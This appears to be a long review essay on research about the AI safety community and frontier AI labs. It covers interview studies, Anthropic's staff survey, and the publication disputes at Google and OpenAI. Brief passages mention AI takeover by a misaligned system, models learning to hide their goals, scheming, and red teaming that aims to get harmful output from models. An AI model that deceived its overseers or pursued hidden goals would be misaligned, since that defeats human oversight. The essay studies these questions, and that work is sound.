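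Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), asking what the first human-level AI would look like, how it might cause a catastrophe, what could prevent one, and what mistakes the community had made. Seven expected the first human-level system to resemble the language models of the time, with improvements, and four expected something quite different. Seven found it at least somewhat plausible that disaster would come through a takeover by a misaligned AI, while two explicitly disagreed. Others worried more about extreme inequality or the collapse of institutions.

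When asked about the community's mistakes, several participants said that it had been too insular, and others mentioned too much theory and too little independent thought. One complaint was that the community had encouraged a race by supporting the leading AI companies. Another, in contrast, was that it had campaigned for an unhelpful pause in development.

McLean acknowledges several limits of the project. He chose participants for their seniority, their variety of opinion, and how easily he could reach them, and everyone he approached took existential risk at least somewhat seriously. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early and influential safety organization, was available, although many participants criticized it. His questions changed as he went along. He warns that if seven people made a point, the other ten didn't necessarily disagree, because the subject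 may not have come up in their interviews.

FAR AI, a safety research organization, published *Big Picture AI Safety*, and FAR AI's founder, Adam Gleave, took part in the study and commented on drafts. McLean's closeness to the community probably helped him get senior people to speak under their own names. Readers can therefore compare their answers with what they have published, but their colleagues and funders could also see what each of them said.

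The interviews are good evidence that people in AI safety held different beliefs in 2023. They don't refute Ahmed and colleagues' claim about shared ways of producing knowledge. People who disagreed about an AI takeover still answered McLean's requests for probabilities and dates.

### Safety, ethics and research on people

Who belongs to the AI safety community depends on how "AI safety" is defined. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) criticizes researchers who identify the field with catastrophic risk. Bias, misinformation and loss of privacy are also harms from AI, and the narrow definition treats them as marginal even though they belong in the field. A sociologist who recruits only people worried about extinction will find a far more uniform group than one who includes everyone trying to prevent harm from AI.

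Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,770 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety. The ethics papers dealt more with injustice and harms that had already occurred, and the safety papers more with what future systems might do, but both discussed concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. The ethics papers came from two conferences, while many of the safety papers came from individual researchers and the websites of 35 laboratories and other organizations. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left out blog posts, which rarely carry usable publication data, and so missed much of the forum writing that Ahmed and colleagues consider central. They say that bringing the two communities together would require anthropological or sociological research.

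A preference for numbers also appears in AI ethics, where researchers dispute what counts as knowledge. Widder (2024) interviewed 75 technologists, including developers, researchers and activists, for *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*. He found that some ethics work had gained legitimacy by relying on numbers and automation, while work based on people's lived experience had more difficulty gaining it.

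That preference may help explain why both fields do so little research on people. Of the 93 safety and ethics researchers surveyed for *Studying People to Study AI*, those in technical areas tended to value human research less and to work less often with people from other disciplines. Lack of time, money and access to participants held researchers back most, and some also reported tensions with mentors or institutions. The survey doesn't show how common these views are across the two fields, because the team recruited mainly through one conference that tries to bring the fields together, and about 71% of respondents worked in academia. Those who volunteered for an interview were probably already interested in human research.

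Some recent criticism of the community relies on thin evidence too. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) coded ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its central claim, while nine discussed their limitations seriously. He presents this as a pilot for a larger study. A paper that announces a new result can seldom cite a replication of it, because nobody has had time to do one. A more informative study would check two years later whether anyone had tried to replicate the ten results, and do the same for ten ordinary machine learning papers.

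Longer fieldwork is beginning to appear. Ahmed told the podcast Overthink about Mollie Gleiberman, a graduate student who distinguishes the causes effective altruists show the public, such as animal welfare, from more contested ideas at the movement's core. *Fan Fiction, Science Fiction, and the Epistemic Community of AI Safety* describes Ahmed's new project on the utopias and dystopias that American AI engineers imagine. Journalists often attend the same gatherings. On a podcast by 80,000 Hours, the writer Jasmine Sun describes her reporting as an anthropology of disruption.

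### Why the community is not the company

Studies of the AI safety community and studies of frontier labs cover different things, even though many members of the community work at the labs. Ahmed and colleagues open their paper with an imaginary student who reads *Superintelligence*, joins a technology company to build language models and spends her evenings reading safety research on forums. The community has clearly influenced her choice of career, but whether she can influence her employer depends on things that no forum records, such as who sets the release date and whether that person knows her.

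The AI safety community and an AI company may also reward different behavior from a researcher who belongs to both. She could gain respect on a forum by publishing an awkward result about a new model, but she might need her employer's permission to publish it. A former OpenAI employee told the publication Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff examined papers before publication, and that most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look. He said this affected which projects people were willing to start. This is one person's account of one company, but it shows how someone could keep the community's beliefs at work and still be unable to follow its publishing norms.

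Researchers cannot easily tell which employees belong to the effective altruism movement. For years Ahmed has met people wearing effective altruist clothing who tell her that they don't really identify with the movement and just like the community. Counting them as members would overestimate the movement's presence in a lab, though relying on self-descriptions would probably underestimate it. Neither count would reveal much about influence, since one believer who runs a company may have more of it than a hundred on its staff.

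The recent survey offers little help with this. Only one of the 17 people interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* worked in industry, and McLean asked his participants about the future of AI rather than their employers' decisions. If most safety researchers favored delaying a dangerous model, it would be worth asking whether a lab's safety staff had argued for a delay. A researcher would have to ask people who were there whether the staff did so and whether anyone listened.

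## Interviews with researchers at frontier labs

Deng and colleagues call responsible AI work on generative AI "substantially under-studied" and don't know whether findings about older systems apply to it. They ask for research at frontier labs because fast, high-stakes work there may lead people to divide responsibility differently.

Researchers have interviewed people from frontier labs, but mostly not about how the labs behave. An interview with a lab employee can cover her opinions about the technology, her own work, or her employer's conduct. For example, a safety researcher might tell an interviewer that AI models will probably learn to hide their goals, that she had nine days to test the latest one for deception, and that the people who approved its release had read her results. She knows her own opinion better than anyone else does. She experienced the nine days of testing firsthand,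 and a colleague or a calendar could confirm her account. But she may have heard about the approval second-hand, and talking about it is the most likely of the three to break a confidentiality agreement.

### Twenty-five interviews about automated AI research

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people about what would happen if AI systems took over the work of AI researchers. Such a system might design a better successor, which could design a better one still. Researchers call a runaway version of this process an intelligence explosion. Seven of the 25 were research scientists at frontier labs, and four were research scientists who had left one. The others were nine academics, two researchers at other big technology companies, a start-up founder and two people at nonprofits.

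Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and followed 14 core questions. The first questions covered how AI would speed up research and whether the participant expected an intelligence explosion. The next two were about whether organizations would release such systems or keep them internal, and whether the participant's colleagues talked about the subject. The last questions covered risks, remedies and "red lines", meaning limits that, if crossed, should trigger a strong response from developers or governments.

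The first author read the transcripts and developed the codes alone, so the team could not measure agreement between coders. For the paper's four charts, the team had Anthropic's model Claude sort participants by their views. Claude received one anonymized transcript at a time and a list of possible positions, including "no clear position", and had to support its choice with quotations.

The published example of the prompt also included the type of organization the participant came from. This is a weakness because the charts compare lab researchers with academics, and a coder who knows that an ambiguous answer came from a lab may read it as the answer labs usually give. The methods section doesn't mention a person checking Claude's labels. Rerunning the prompt without the organization type would show whether it affected the labels, but outsiders probably can't, because the team promised participants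 it would delete the transcripts when the research was complete.

Participants could also withdraw or change their answers within 48 hours, and they could review their quotations. The paper may therefore leave out some franker remarks.

### What the participants feared and expected

Twenty of the 25 participants named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason (18 transcripts) was that it would make every other risk worse by speeding everything up. In 17 transcripts, participants worried that people and institutions would not be able to keep pace.

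The figure of 20 needs some care because recruitment favored people already interested in the subject, and because participants had spent much of the interview discussing this risk before the interviewer asked how it compared with others. Their reasons are more informative than the total. Fifteen participants, for instance, distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones.

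The worry that competition would push companies to use such systems too quickly came up in only three interviews. Lab researchers may feel less of the launch pressure that responsible AI staff complained about, but the interviewers also didn't ask about it.

Field and colleagues report in their abstract that 17 of 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve research-capable AI for internal use. In the body of the paper, they count only the 20 who answered clearly. Half of these (ten people) expected internal use, a fifth (four) expected public release, and the other six gave mixed answers. Even if all six mixed answers counted as internal use, the total would be 16, one fewer than in the abstract.

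The paper doesn't explain the difference. The abstract's wording is broader and includes governments and a gradual shift, so the 17 could come from a different reading of the transcripts. The 17 might also be a mistake, because two other findings in the paper have the same count. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) repeats the 50% and 20% but not the 17 of 25. The safer figure is half of those who gave a clear answer.

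The arguments on each side were mostly about money. In 12 transcripts, participants said releasing such a system would help competitors. One former lab researcher thought $100,000 of computing power might do research worth $1 million in salaries, which would make selling access to the system a poor bargain. The start-up founder argued that labs have to raise billions of dollars a year and need growing revenue to show investors. Both were predicting what companies would do rather than reporting decisions already made.

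### Why lab researchers and academics disagreed

Most of the frontier-lab researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research. Academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles. The two groups' views overlapped, though. One professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work, while a lab researcher expected gradual change that everyone could observe.

All the participants at frontier labs said that colleagues regularly discussed AI improving itself and that the company encouraged this. One was impressed that leaders brought up their worries without prompting. A doctoral student said that someone who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor said that skepticism was part of academic culture and that academics take a lack of criticism as a sign of ignorance.

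Field lists three explanations that participants offered. People who believe in the technology are more likely to join a lab. Once there, they see progress and watch old objections turn out to be wrong. Companies also have a reason to exaggerate, because they answer to investors. These explanations could all be true, and interviews at a single point in time can't separate them. If belief came first, future lab employees would already differ from their classmates at university. If experience changed their minds, their answers would change in the year after joining. The four former lab researchers held mixed views, but four people are too few to settle the question.

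Field and colleagues go further than their evidence when they suggest that participants' views reflect "broader institutional positions". They base this on participants' reports that their colleagues and organizations held similar views. A scientist may know what colleagues think without knowing what the company has decided. Open discussion is also weak evidence of caution, because Kunda's engineers at "Tech" could speak freely too, and this changed little about how they worked.

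### The two smaller predecessors

*Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), a report for Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, describes interviews with eight researchers. The British government's AI Security Institute funded the work. Participants discussed their research tasks, when AI might take over those tasks, and how to test whether it could. They thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and expected the first changes to come in coding. Most predicted that an AI that could solve the engineering tests of the time would speed up research significantly.

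For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress* (2025), Jared Leibowich, Nikola Jurkovic and Tom Davidson interviewed five current or past employees of leading AI companies in March 2024. They asked the interviewees to imagine that an AI company had replaced each employee with 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human. This would give the company 900 times as much mental labor, but its supply of computer chips would grow only at the usual rate.

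Each researcher first chose a project they had worked on that lasted at least a month, and estimated how much faster the copies would have finished it. They then discussed AI progress in general, which they thought might go 2 to 20 times faster, though they were very uncertain. Most saw computing power as the main limit, since experiments still take time to run however quickly someone thinks of them. The interviewers had found all five participants through their own professional networks, and believed the group best represented researchers who expected fairly rapid progress.

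One researcher also said that executives can slow the flow of information and that parts of a company may do things of doubtful value. An interviewer studying the company would have wanted to know which executives and what information, but these interviewers were asking where AI labor could save time, so they had no particular reason to pursue either question.

### Red-teamers and benchmark developers

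Two studies from 2026 come closer to everyday safety work. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 22 people who create or reuse datasets for red teaming. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, in this case by writing prompts that lead a language model to produce harmful output.

Twenty participants treated red teaming as a search through an almost endless number of possible prompts. They cared about how often attacks succeeded and how wide a range the prompts covered. The other two treated it more like detecting hate speech or contradictions, where someone has already labeled the right answers. Nineteen worked only with single prompts, so their datasets would miss a harm that appears ten messages into a conversation. This choice affects what a developer means when it reports that a model passed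 its safety tests.

The interviewers read each participant's published datasets and papers beforehand and based their questions on them, which made it harder for people to describe an idealized version of their work. But the study provides little evidence about companies. Fifteen participants were doctoral students and one was in high school. Only three of the 16 people invited from industry took part, and the paper doesn't name their employers. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues say they relied on interviews partly because companies keep red teaming confidential, as academics often do until they publish.

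For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks, four in industry and one at a university, between November 2025 and January 2026. A safety benchmark is a set of prompts or tasks with a method for scoring a model's answers. The industry developers said they did not use published benchmarks to evaluate their own products and relied instead on internal red teaming, usage records and user feedback. Only one of the five regularly updated a benchmark after publishing it.

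If frontier labs work the same way, the published scores that outsiders compare may play little part in a decision to release a model. The study can't show that frontier labs do, because Li and colleagues don't name the participants' employers either. They had trouble recruiting in industry and found participants mainly through their own networks and social media. One participant suspected that companies publicize benchmarks as part of a "PR campaign", but this was an informed opinion about the industry rather than an account of how a particular company chose what to publish.

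### How little the questions concern the employer

The five studies had 65 participants in total. At least 11, all in Field and colleagues' study, worked or had worked at a frontier lab. Forethought's five interviewees from leading AI companies would bring this to 16, unless the same anonymous person took part in both studies. The number could be higher because two of the studies don't name participants' employers. All 11 were research scientists, rather than lawyers, security officers, product managers or executives, who may know more about why a release went ahead.

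| Study | Participants | Opinions about technology | Own work | Employer's conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field and colleagues | 25 | 12 of 14 core questions | 1 question, on motivation | 1 question, on conversations among colleagues |
| Owen | 8 | Predictions and views on AI tests | Research tasks | Not among the stated topics |
| Forethought | 5 | Speed of progress after full automation | One past project | Not among the stated topics |
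| Alvarado Garcia and colleagues | 22 | What red teaming means | Creating, reusing and evaluating datasets | Not among the stated topics |
| Li and colleagues | 5 | What good benchmark upkeep would require | Building and using benchmarks | Who decided to change a benchmark |

Some of these classifications are debatable. The table counts Field and colleagues' question about whether organizations would release research-capable AI as an opinion, because it asks for a prediction about organizations in general. It could also be read as a question about the employer, since they put it under the heading "Organizational Dynamics". Even if that question were moved, only two of the 14 would deal with conduct. Before the interview, participants were also told that they were speaking for themselves and not necessarily for any organization. This is a sensible protection, but it steers them away from describing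 the organization.

The interviewers had good reasons for their choices. Asking for predictions makes sense in a study of when AI might automate research, and more people will agree to an interview that doesn't put their job at risk. But the answers don't show how well a lab has prepared for automated research, because a scientist who fears it may work for a company that has prepared carefully or for one that has done nothing.

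### A limited search for newer studies

A single search of a large preprint archive in early October 2026 found no study since mid-2025 that had observed work inside a frontier lab or asked its staff how the company made safety decisions. This is only weak evidence that no such study exists, because one could be in a sociology journal, a dissertation or a book, or be awaiting publication. Anthropic has published research on its own staff, but that research is about how they use its AI.

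The closest results don't rely on interviews with lab employees. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies on the safety policies they publish. OpenAI received 75% for explaining how it decides whether to release a model, and 0% for having a regular risk committee at management level, because its policy mentioned none. Under that policy, the chief executive or an appointee makes the final decision after hearing from an internal advisory group. A reader can't learn from the policy how often the leadership has rejected the group's advice, or whether the group softens its advice when it expects a rejection.

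*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes a role-play in which a team of four tested a method for making these decisions. They played roles at a fictional robotics company and examined whether it could rely on Google DeepMind's published argument about scheming, which is when a model secretly pursues its own goals. Such an exercise can expose gaps in a method, but its participants don't face real launch deadlines or pressure from a boss.

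Interviews about conduct could borrow Forethought's opening and start from a real episode. An interviewer might ask a participant to recall the last time a safety test gave a worrying result, then ask who saw it, how long before the planned release it came, and what changed. If the participant knows of no such episode, that would be worth recording too. Deng and colleagues go further and recommend long-term fieldwork and embedding researchers in companies, though they accept that access is a serious obstacle.

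Employees' opinions are becoming easier to learn without interviews. Field reports that 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies have signed a public statement warning that their companies "could be close to automating AI research", and that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Field also proposes that CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, run a permanent program of anonymous interviews with researchers at the leading companies to learn what they observe and expect. Interviewers could also ask about safety decisions, although employees may be even more reluctant to describe these to a government agency than to a sociologist.

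## Studies written by employees about their own companies

A frontier lab can turn away outside sociologists, but it already employs people who know how to run interviews and who spend time with their colleagues informally. When employees study their own company, social scientists call it insider research. Employees of technology companies also write about practitioners at other firms and join academic research teams, so a company affiliation on a paper doesn't necessarily mean that the paper studies that company.

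### Who employs the authors

An employee can study colleagues and publish under her own name, as Kneese did when she wrote about working as a company ethnographer. A company can publish an official study of its staff. A corporate researcher may interview people at other firms, and an academic team may include a co-author from industry. Strictly speaking, only a study of the author's own employer is insider research, but an employer can influence what its staff publish in any of these cases.

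Rakova and colleagues interviewed people at 19 organizations. At the time, Rakova worked at both Accenture, a consulting firm, and the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that several large technology companies founded. Her co-authors came from Accenture, Spotify and the Partnership. Interviewees at other companies had little reason to fear that the researchers would affect their promotions, but they may have wondered what a consulting firm would do with an account of their company's problems.

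Andrew Smart, the Google Research member of Ali and colleagues' team, did none of the interviews, so participants didn't have to talk to a Google researcher. Ali and colleagues don't say in their methods section whether Smart could read the transcripts before the team changed the names, which would have mattered to any participant who worked at Google.

The review by Deng and colleagues also mixes the two groups, with five authors at Microsoft Research and four at universities. All nine had published studies that met the review's criteria, so they were partly summarizing their own work. They report that about 87% of the 161 papers had an author from academia and about 20% had one from industry. These shares add up to about 107%, so at least 7% of the papers, or about 11, had both. An industry author may have studied another company, as when a Microsoft researcher interviews people at banks,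 so the 20% doesn't show how many papers were insider studies.

### What Anthropic asked its staff

In August 2025 a team at Anthropic led by Saffron Huang surveyed 132 of the company's engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Anthropic (2025) published the results that December as *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. Sixty-eight of the survey respondents answered notices in internal Slack channels. The other 64 replied to direct messages that the team sent to 207 members of 20 groups picked from the organization chart. The interviewees were the first 53 people to respond. The team then analyzed 200,000 internal transcripts from Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to see how staff had used it in February and August 2025.

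On average, staff estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their work and got 50% more done because of it. They estimated that these figures had been 28% and 20% a year earlier. They thought that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not otherwise have been done. Yet more than half said they could fully hand over no more than a fifth of their work. In the transcripts, Claude Code's longest run of actions without human input averaged about 21 in August, up from about 10 in February.

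In the interviews, engineers described taking on work outside their specialty, such as building user interfaces. One senior engineer was sad that junior colleagues came with fewer questions now that they could ask Claude. Some worried about losing skills, including the ones they needed to check Claude's code. Another person felt like they were coming to work every day "to put myself out of a job".

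Anthropic acknowledges that people with strong feelings about Claude may have been more likely to respond, that few people remember accurately how productive they were a year ago, and that staff may have flattered the company's product because their answers weren't anonymous. It also cites work by the nonprofit METR, which found that experienced developers overestimated how much AI sped them up. As a partial check on the survey, Anthropic reports that the number of code changes merged per engineer per day rose 67% after its engineering organization adopted Claude Code. This supports the claim of greater output, though many of the additional changes could be minor.

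The company also published the questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, which has two problems that the write-up doesn't mention. The question on productivity offers six grades of improvement but only one answer for getting less done. An engineer slowed 40% by Claude would tick the same box as one slowed 5%, so the average can't fully reflect a large loss. Staff also estimated their earlier use of "Claude/other AI tools" but their current use of Claude alone, which probably makes the growth in their use of Claude look smaller than it was.

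None of the 24 questions is about safety testing, release decisions or what happens when someone raises a concern. The first question is the respondent's name. The interviews may have covered those subjects, but Anthropic published no list of interview questions, and the quotations it selected are about working with Claude. One interviewee said they worried about losing coding skills mainly because it would make supervising AI harder. That is relevant to safety, but it doesn't show how the company handles a bad test result.

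Google has studied its own engineers with a stronger design, a randomized trial. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), by Elise Paradis and colleagues, reports a trial with 96 Google engineers and estimates that AI features cut the time for a complex task by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. Random assignment removes much of the bias from memory and enthusiasm. But the trial, like Anthropic's survey, was about productivity, a comfortable subject for a company that sells AI tools.

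### What employees can see

Anthropic's researchers got replies from 31% of the people they messaged, while about one in six or seven of the people outsiders approached agreed to an interview. These rates aren't strictly comparable, since filling in a colleague's survey takes less effort than talking to a stranger for an hour. Still, Anthropic's researchers conducted 53 interviews inside their own lab, almost five times the number of current and former lab researchers that Field and colleagues reached across the industry.

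An insider can also use records that no outsider would get, such as the 200,000 transcripts, and compare them with what people remember. She also knows the local vocabulary, which helps her avoid misreading documents. Anyone who had filled in a NASA waiver would have kept the investigators from misreading them. And she can talk to the same engineer before and after a release, whereas most outside interviewers meet a participant once.

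Familiarity can also be a disadvantage. An employee who has attended fifty launch meetings may no longer notice that the person responsible for testing always speaks last and for only two minutes, while an outsider might ask why.

### Google and the review of research papers

Employees usually need their company's approval before they publish research. Eight current and former Google employees told Reuters that the standard review looked for problems such as leaked trade secrets. *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020), a Reuters story carried by Insurance Journal, reports that Google added another round of review that year. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before taking up certain subjects, including face analysis, the oil industry and bias in Google's own services.

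In at least three cases, according to the same report, Google asked authors not to portray its technology negatively. A senior manager told researchers who had written a paper on content recommendation systems to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they needn't hide the real challenges. The draft had included concerns that such systems could promote disinformation and political polarization. The published version said instead that the systems could promote accurate information and diversity of content. The researchers also removed all references to Google products.

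Another edit is easier to defend than turning a list of harms into a list of benefits, which changes what readers learn. Researchers had found that AI models could reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material. After more than 100 emails with reviewers, they deleted a passage on how this might break the law, and Google still published the finding. A company can reasonably stop its computer scientists from giving legal opinions about its products.

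The published paper on recommendation systems also did not credit Google researchers, and Reuters could not determine why. If other papers leave out company researchers too, counts of author affiliations, such as Deng and colleagues' 20%, will understate company involvement.

Google declined to comment on the Reuters story. On its website, the company promised scientists "substantial" freedom. Jeff Dean, the head of its AI research, said its researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the past year. Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's AI ethics team with Timnit Gebru, saw a risk of censorship if the company blocked papers for reasons unrelated to high-quality peer review.

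#### Two accounts of Gebru's departure

Gebru left Google in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces both her email about what had happened and Dean's reply.

Gebru wrote that she had told public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and had sent the draft to more than 30 researchers for feedback. For two months the policy staff only asked her for updates. Then, at a meeting called with a few hours' notice, her manager's manager told her to retract the paper. She later learned that her manager could read her the criticisms from a confidential document, but she was not supposed to know who had written it. She sent a detailed response and was again told to retract the paper.

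Dean wrote that the authors had given reviewers one day's notice instead of the required two weeks, and had submitted the paper to a conference without waiting. Reviewers from several departments then found that the paper ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. According to Dean, Gebru said she would leave unless Google met several conditions, including naming everyone managers had consulted. Dean says Google accepted her resignation, but Gebru says Google fired her.

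Other evidence casts doubt on Dean's account of the review. Vice describes a letter in which the employee group Google Walkout for Real Change cited internal data showing that most approvals came right before a deadline and 41% came after it. *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (MIT Technology Review, 2020) describes an early draft with 128 references. The draft did mention work on efficiency and on measuring bias, but argued that this work had not gone far enough. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review.

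Google therefore seems to have held this paper to an unusual standard, whether or not Gebru resigned. Reuters could not establish that the paper had gone through the "sensitive topics" review, so that review may have been separate from the one the paper received. Academic journals also hide reviewers' names, but their editors don't usually have a financial stake in the product a paper discusses, and an author can submit a rejected paper to another journal.

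In February 2021 Google finished an internal inquiry into the affair and declined to publish the findings. Dean apologized for the company's lack of sensitivity, and Google promised a simpler publication process, according to Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021). Mitchell had already lost access to her email. A source told Axios that she had used scripts to search her messages for discriminatory treatment of Gebru, while Google said it was investigating why she had downloaded many files and shared them outside the company. Google dismissed her the same day Dean apologized, citing a review of her conduct, according to Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021).

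Competition has since given Google another reason to restrict papers. In 2025, seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists described stricter vetting to the Financial Times, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* reports a six-month delay for strategically important papers. Such a delay mostly affects technical methods. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* relays the more worrying claim that the lab held back results in which Google's own models did worse.

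### OpenAI and its economists

Tom Cunningham, an economist on OpenAI's economic research team, left the company in September 2025. He had co-authored research on how people use ChatGPT, according to *Tom Cunningham*, his staff profile at METR, where he now works. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which relies on reporting by WIRED, he wrote in his farewell message to colleagues of a tension between serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm".

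WIRED's unnamed sources said at least one other member of the team had left in recent months. Some of them thought OpenAI had grown more reluctant to publish research on harms such as job losses and preferred to publish good news, such as a report that its AI saved users 40 to 60 minutes a day. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* also draws on WIRED's reporting, so it isn't independent confirmation.

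OpenAI denies suppressing research. A spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, told WIRED that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Aaron Chatterji as its first chief economist in 2024. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that he did not want to avoid hard subjects. He argued that people expect OpenAI to "take agency for the outcomes" because the company itself puts AI into the world. This could mean publishing a troubling finding together with a plan for dealing with it, or withholding the finding until somebody has a plan, which could take a long time for a problem like layoffs.

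Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, made a similar complaint before Cunningham did. When he left in October 2024, he said he found it hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was breaking up his team, which included a sub-team on economic research.

The public evidence about OpenAI is less detailed than the evidence about Google. Reporters could compare drafts of Google papers with the final versions. The eWeek and Gizmodo accounts of OpenAI don't identify any paper that managers blocked or any sentence that they changed. Cunningham's complaint is good evidence of a conflict over the team's purpose, but not good evidence that OpenAI suppressed a particular result.

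### How the pressure could affect studies of staff

Gebru's paper was about language models and Cunningham's team studied the economy, so neither dispute was about interviews with employees. It still seems reasonable to infer that insider research would meet similar resistance, because managers who object to criticism of a product will probably object to criticism of themselves.

Suppose an employee's draft reports that 11 of 20 engineers thought nobody read their test results. A reviewer who wants a positive tone could change this to "engineers saw opportunities to share test results more widely". The new sentence isn't false, but readers would no longer learn that there was a problem.

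Employees may also soften what they write before any reviewer sees it. Both leaders of Google's ethics team lost their jobs within three months, and colleagues elsewhere presumably noticed. Emily Bender, a tenured professor who wrote the disputed paper with Gebru, discussed it with MIT Technology Review but asked the magazine not to name her co-authors at Google for fear of repercussions. When academics and employees write a paper together, the academics can therefore discuss it publicly, but the employees still carry most of the risk.

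The people being interviewed have their own reasons for caution. An engineer who tells a colleague that her manager ignored a warning has to trust that colleague to keep her name private, and she may still see both of them at work. The frank remarks in Anthropic's study don't show that staff would be equally frank about a manager's mistakes. An engineer who expects to lose his job to Claude is agreeing with the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has repeatedly warned that AI could automate large amounts of office work.

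The choice of questions may matter more than any editing of the findings. If a company never asks staff about release decisions, it has no awkward answers to suppress, and its researchers can report everything they found in good faith.

### What a reader needs to know

Readers can judge these pressures better if the authors disclose who controlled the work. Anthropic's study is a useful test case because the company published more about its methods than many firms would.

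| What a reader needs to know | What Anthropic disclosed |
|---|---|
| Who wrote the study and what they did | Seven named authors, with specific roles for five |
| What the employer could gain from the results | Not among the stated limitations, although Anthropic sells Claude |
| How the authors found participants | Both recruitment methods, but not how many people saw the Slack notices |
| Who could see answers with names attached | Only that the answers were not anonymous |
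| What the authors asked | All the survey questions, but no list of interview questions |
| Who could demand changes or stop publication | Names of people who gave feedback or support, but not who had to approve the text |
| What the company removed or held back | Nothing |

The study does well on its methods but poorly on control over what was published. This hardly matters for some findings. Readers can accept that some engineers worry about their skills, since the company had little reason to invent that. But they can't tell whether other engineers said something more damaging that was left out of the post. Four outside scholars commented on the work, but their involvement would be more informative if readers knew whether they had seen the full results or only a draft.

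A company could go further by letting a university team run the interviews and keep the interviewees' names, under a contract that guarantees publication. The company could still check the text for trade secrets, and the team could report how many passages it was asked to cut.

Disclosures in published papers don't help with studies that are never published. Medical researchers address a similar problem by registering clinical trials before starting them, so that others can see which results were never reported. An AI company could likewise publish the title and main question of each staff study when it starts, and outsiders could ask about any that remained unpublished two years later.

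## What people say in interviews and what they do at work

Employees who study their own company and outside sociologists both rely mostly on what people tell them about their work. Sociologists have long argued about how much such accounts reveal about what people do. The question matters for research on AI practitioners because most of it consists of interviews.

### The case for watching people

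Jerolmack and Khan (2014) argue in *Talk Is Cheap* that researchers who want to explain what people do should observe them doing it.

People's reports often don't match their conduct. In the 1930s Richard LaPiere traveled around the United States with a young Chinese couple and visited 251 hotels, restaurants and campgrounds. Only one refused to serve them. When he asked the same businesses six months later whether they would accept a Chinese guest, only one said yes. Devah Pager and Lincoln Quillian later found a gap in the other direction. Employers' survey answers implied that a black applicant with a criminal record would get a call back 61.7% of the time, but when such men applied, the rate was 14.7%. Because people may behave better or worse than they say they will, a researcher can't fix the problem by discounting every flattering answer.

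Their second premise is that this gap usually isn't due to lying or clumsy interviewing. In a study from the 1950s, factory workers exaggerated how often they went to union meetings. The researcher thought that, largely without realizing it, they were saying how often it was appropriate to go. A product manager who is asked how often she reads fairness reports may similarly describe what a good product manager does. If so, a more skilled interviewer wouldn't get a more accurate number from her.

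The third premise is that people decide together what to do, in particular situations. Suppose the same manager sincerely says in an interview that she would delay a launch if a test showed serious bias. A month later, she is in a meeting where the head of sales has promised a customer a date and nobody else objects. She didn't face that social pressure when she answered the interviewer.

Jerolmack and Khan conclude that inferring what people do in a situation from what they say about it is an error, which they call the "attitudinal fallacy". They make an exception for kinds of statements that research has shown to predict conduct, such as statements about voting. Researchers would need similar evidence before treating an interviewee's "I would delay the launch" as a forecast.

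Observation can reveal differences that interviews miss. The sociologist Annette Lareau interviewed working-class and middle-class mothers, who expressed similar beliefs about raising children. When she watched the families, she found that middle-class parents filled their children's days with organized activities and negotiated with them, while working-class parents gave their children more free time but set firm rules. Staff at two AI companies might likewise describe the same commitment to safety but run very different launch meetings.

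### The case for asking them

Lamont and Swidler (2014) reply in *Methodological Pluralism and the Possibilities and Limits of Interviewing* that whether attitudes match behavior is too narrow a question. They use interviews mainly to learn how people classify the world, whom they compare themselves with, and what lets them think of themselves as good. An observer would have to wait for people to raise these subjects, which they might never do.

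They also point out that much of a person's situation is invisible to an observer, including a prison record and whether relatives could help in an emergency. At an AI company, an observer might see an engineer stay silent while colleagues dismiss a test result. The observer would have to ask her to learn whether she is silent because she agrees with them, because her visa depends on her job, or because she raised the same objection last year and lost the argument.

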